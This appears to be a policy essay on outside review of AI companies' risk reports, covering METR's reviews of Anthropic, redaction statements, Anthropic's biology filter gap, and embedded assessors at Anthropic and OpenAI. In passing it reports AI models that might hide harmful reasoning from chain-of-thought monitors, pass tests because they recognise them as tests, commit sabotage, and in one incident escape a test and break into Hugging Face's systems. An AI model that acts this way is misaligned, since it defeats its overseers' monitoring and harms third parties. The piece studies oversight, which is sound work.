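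Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more concerned that there might be other gaps it did not know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on the disclosure, thezvi (2026) agreed that this was the right thing to worry about. Separately, an outside tip in April 2026 led the company to a few contractors who had gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological filters.

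The gap also contradicted Anthropic's earlier assurances. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it manually vetted the users it exempted from the filters, checking that their organisations were legitimate and handled information securely. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) again listed manual vetting as a protection, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as low, and admits that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. An independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), called this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

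Anthropic had redacted all of one appendix of the February report, but a reviewer who read the unredacted version would probably have accepted the same mistaken rating, because the people who wrote it had overlooked the problem. A legal duty to keep a committee fully informed would not have helped, since a company cannot report what it does not know. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not have helped either, because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to test the filters or examine the company's systems directly.

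### Commercial interest in both directions

Amodei himself has pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks, given the money and power at stake, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The article also mentions the opposite suspicion, that AI leaders encourage fear to get regulations that suit them. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures offer some support for both views.

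The February rating was too reassuring, and it stood for six months. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic knew it was wrong, but a company that benefits from a low rating has less reason to look for mistakes in it. Anthropic has also changed its threshold for models that could help people create new biological weapons, from a model that could "significantly help" such people to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A model that might have crossed the old threshold can therefore stay below the new one without becoming any safer. There may be good scientific reasons for the change, and thezvi found the new focus reasonable as a main scenario, but worried that it left out other ways a model could help. Anyone can debate the change using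 the published wording, without access to hazardous evidence.

Anthropic also retrained the biology filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block far fewer harmless requests. It consulted internal and outside experts and checked that the new filters still generally caught harmful requests. Fewer mistaken refusals both help scientists and make the product easier to sell, so the change is weak evidence about the company's motives.

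The September report could support the opposite suspicion, because a report about catching dangerous customers might have improved Anthropic's image at a useful time. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic also published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over concerns that AI developers, including Anthropic, were acting irresponsibly. The report presents Claude as useful to foreign scientists who go to great trouble to reach it, and it recommends customer checks that are hard to impose on models anyone can download.

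Some of what Anthropic disclosed was plainly unhelpful to a company about to sell shares. It revealed that a customer it had banned returned within days, and that its filters had been off for 50,000 contractors. thezvi thought Anthropic had revealed much more than it had to. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the public knows most about the failures of a company that looked for and reported them. If customers and legislators treat that company as the most dangerous one, its competitors will have a reason not to look for their own failures. Legally requiring every large developer to report such failures would put candid companies at less of a disadvantage.

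The evidence shows fairly clearly that companies leave out harmless details, such as a scoring range or a count of worrying projects, that would let outsiders judge for themselves. It does not show that commercial interest pushes companies consistently towards alarm or reassurance. thezvi's favourable view of the August report depended on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting its worst failures, which only someone with access to the company's records could test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of these reports but had not done so for the August one.

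## What outside reviewers inside AI companies have been able to do

Since 2025 METR has read evidence that Anthropic withholds from the public, and by November 2026 it had published five reviews of the company's risk reports. It found mistakes that no outsider could have spotted, and it told readers whether the hidden passages mattered. But none of the reviews covered biology, and Anthropic gave METR access through voluntary agreements.

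### A wrong answer about training

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from earlier tests. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or reject.

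Some of these assumptions concerned the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Companies can read this reasoning to catch a model that is planning something harmful, but this check is less reliable if training has taught the model to leave suspicious thoughts out. Anthropic first said that it had put negligible pressure on the model to do this. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could easily have been an honest mistake. The problem came to light because METR could ask a follow-up question, which someone reading the finished report cannot do.

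METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used to train the newer models.

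The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but listed nine minor and three significant disagreements with the final draft. The main one was that Opus 4 might act on harmful aims without putting them into words. An earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and six significant disagreements, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publishing.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's and the public's interests fairly, and whether they hid anything relevant to METR's disagreements. METR judged the redactions small and reasonable. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned the increase in computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information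 with the reviewers.

### Counting a missing answer as a no

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but called several of the supporting arguments weak. The model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limits of its abilities.

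METR was able to publish some faults that it had learned about privately. An automated check of Anthropic's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. One set of experiments had methodological problems and probably made the model look more capable than it was. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

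Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. METR could tell readers whether each of the five redactions was made for safety or business reasons.

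METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the most critical of the early reviews. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating scientific research, and so could not cause a catastrophe that way. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

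Five employees first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR read the survey questions and summaries of these conversations, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Nobody could have found this error from the published report alone. An equivalent error in a biology trial, such as counting participants who dropped out as failures, would be just as hard to detect and might matter more.

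METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. An attestation needs to give reasons, because readers would have missed METR's most important finding if it had published only a sentence saying that it agreed.

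Anthropic could veto the entire review at the time, but it did not do so or redact anything. It also let METR tell people that the review was under way, so they would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### Hidden evidence that made things look worse

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

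Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version convinced them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the 2025 review, by contrast, the redactions hid nothing that made Anthropic's case look worse.

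The reviewers had much more access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including extensive data from outside Anthropic's report. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for this risk.

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time. Anthropic may have been right every time, or METR may be reluctant to reject a company's conclusion outright, and readers can't tell which from the verdicts alone. METR's detailed criticisms are better evidence that it would report a serious problem, especially those from May, when it rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted the conclusion.

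### Telling readers whether redactions matter

METR's most useful idea for withheld biology findings may be its *redaction statement*, a short notice of whether anything hidden from readers was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started running without anyone's knowledge or permission, begins with one. In the statement, METR says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. If they had made other important redactions, METR would have issued a qualified statement.

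A reviewer of an uplift trial could do the same for each conclusion. For example, the reviewer might write in the notice that the hidden passages did not affect their conclusion about whether the company ran the trial properly, but were essential to their opinion that the laboratory step was a serious obstacle. Readers would then know which claim they were taking on trust, and an attacker would learn nothing about the step.

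The statement is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgement about what is important. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not think these cuts significant enough to mention individually. METR also admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Its stated reason is that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

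Each company could also leave the exercise unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its private information. If a company had left after reading a damaging draft, the public would not have known. Readers can treat a company's silence as a bad sign only if they know it was asked to speak. METR did win one concession in its agreements, which gave no company the right to approve the final report.

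### Claude's review of Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic also had one of its own models review part of the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. The review took 24 minutes.

Claude called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. Claude said one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked in. Its third criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, which Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic agreed that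 the criticisms were fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

This reviewer was hardly independent, as Claude pointed out at the start of the review. Anthropic trained it, instructed it and decided whether to publish the result. The report was also about Claude models, so any flaw that made them untrustworthy might have affected the review. A sympathetic reviewer's criticisms are more informative than its praise, and Claude's criticism about the redacted incident is consistent with METR's view that the withheld examples made the company's position look worse.

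The method could still help with biology. A model can search far more records than a person can, so fewer people have to read dangerous transcripts. An outside reviewer could make the result more trustworthy by choosing the model and the questions and planting known errors for the model to find. The company could run the chosen model on its own computers so that no hazardous material left the company.

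### Biology has had less outside review

METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report, explaining that it lacked the relevant expertise. One of those sections contained the risk rating that Anthropic later raised after discovering that its filters had been off for contractors.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose employee defended withheld evidence in the *Propaganda or Science* thread, does have expertise in biology. Its published report on one of Anthropic's risk reports describes how an outside assessor could reach a public conclusion after seeing all the private data behind the company's judgement and asking follow-up questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more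 limited rights to publish, although SecureBio is the evaluator that knows most about biology.

SecureBio's independence is also limited. Like other biosecurity groups, it would probably check a reassuring claim more closely than an alarming one. It also designed a virology test that Anthropic uses. If a finding depended heavily on a model's score on that test, someone outside SecureBio should judge whether the test measures the right thing.

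Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. It did let outsiders test a nearly final version for other dangers, such as acting autonomously.

The published evidence makes Anthropic's conclusion plausible but relies heavily on a few experts' opinions of the model's advice. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test, on designing RNA sequences, limited the model to a million tokens (fragments of text), and the model might have done better with more. An assessor with access could have read the experts' notes and asked for another run with a higher limit, without Anthropic having to publish anything hazardous.

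METR's experience is only a partial guide to how such a review would go. Most of the redactions it examined in detail protected commercial secrets, and it could explain its conclusions without the redacted material. In a biology finding, the hidden passage may be the main evidence. METR also drew reassurance from months of Opus 4.6 use without a serious incident. A biological weapon could take much longer to make, so a few months without incident after a model's release would be weaker evidence of safety.

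But biological risk is easier to measure than the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, verifiable claims about loss of control, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. In biology, an uplift trial produces a number, and a company can publish in advance what result would count as dangerous. A reviewer can then check the result against that standard with less personal judgement.

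### Embedded assessors

An *embedded assessor* is an outside reviewer with employee-like access inside an AI company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such work could reveal a switched-off filter that a reviewer would miss by only reading the company's reports.

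The second attempt was less successful. In the summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

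In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised to admit embedded assessors. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions. These terms are considerably better than those METR had agreed to earlier for the October review.

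A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each has a different subject, and none is studying biology. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Apollo Research will have six staff spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

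Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the strictest known terms. Transluce staff have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. They will study at least one model that exists only inside the company, but cannot publish any results about it. Under a similar rule, an assessor who found that an unreleased model could help beginners carry out dangerous virology could not publish that finding.

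Transluce has some protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also bring complaints to the committee.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by a junior employee, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an employee's warning if no document supports it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not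 simply because a finding is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but thought the company had not kept Altman's promise.

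| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | Intelligence committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Federal law |
| Scope | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | One agreed subject or more per assessor | Intelligence activities generally |
| Who chooses the reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Congress |
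| Control over publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Redactions and requests for delay; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models | The President can object, but the full chamber can overrule him |
| Duration | As long as Anthropic allows | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Until Congress changes the rules |

The largest difference is who can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, who have a legal right to be there. Inspectors at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses also have a legal right to be on site.

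Gyges also argues that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms partly answer this objection, but not the one about revocation, since a company is more likely to end an arrangement after a damaging report than after a mildly critical one.

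A more varied group of assessors would help. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would have reason to question an alarming biology finding because its business depends on people sharing open models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. For biology, Hugging Face would probably have to bring in virologists.

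### Where an assessor can take a serious concern

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), set out what companies and assessors need to agree before an embedded assessment starts. They consider seven questions: the subject of the assessment, the information available, its length, its timing, the contract, publication, and what happens when a problem is serious. Brundage and others had argued earlier that AI oversight could borrow from industries with on-site inspection, but had not worked out how embedded assessments should operate.

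A company can disclose nothing about an outside review, state only that it took place, or publish a short summary or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, including any recommendations the company has not yet acted on. The company could redact sensitive information, but the assessor would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions mattered. If the company refused a request for information, it would give the assessor its reasons.

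For biology, assessors can probably safely publish no more about the experiments themselves than a summary with a redaction statement. They can be much more open about the review process. Without helping anyone make a weapon, they could report how many people they interviewed, which requests the company refused and whether it had followed their earlier advice.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee responsible for responding to an assessor's serious findings, and taking unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, they would have assessors take particularly serious concerns to the government if those routes fail. This order makes sense for most faults in a company's monitoring, but it may be too slow for evidence that a model already on sale can help people make a biological weapon. A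 contract covering biology should therefore let the assessor contact the government immediately.

The GovAI paper, which focuses on risks from companies' internal use of AI, advises companies and assessors to plan for disclosures that the law compels. These would include disclosures under a congressional subpoena, though the paper does not propose a role for Congress. A confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse an assessor from complying with a subpoena, so embedded assessors could be valuable witnesses. They know which tests the company ran and could tell a committee which documents to demand.
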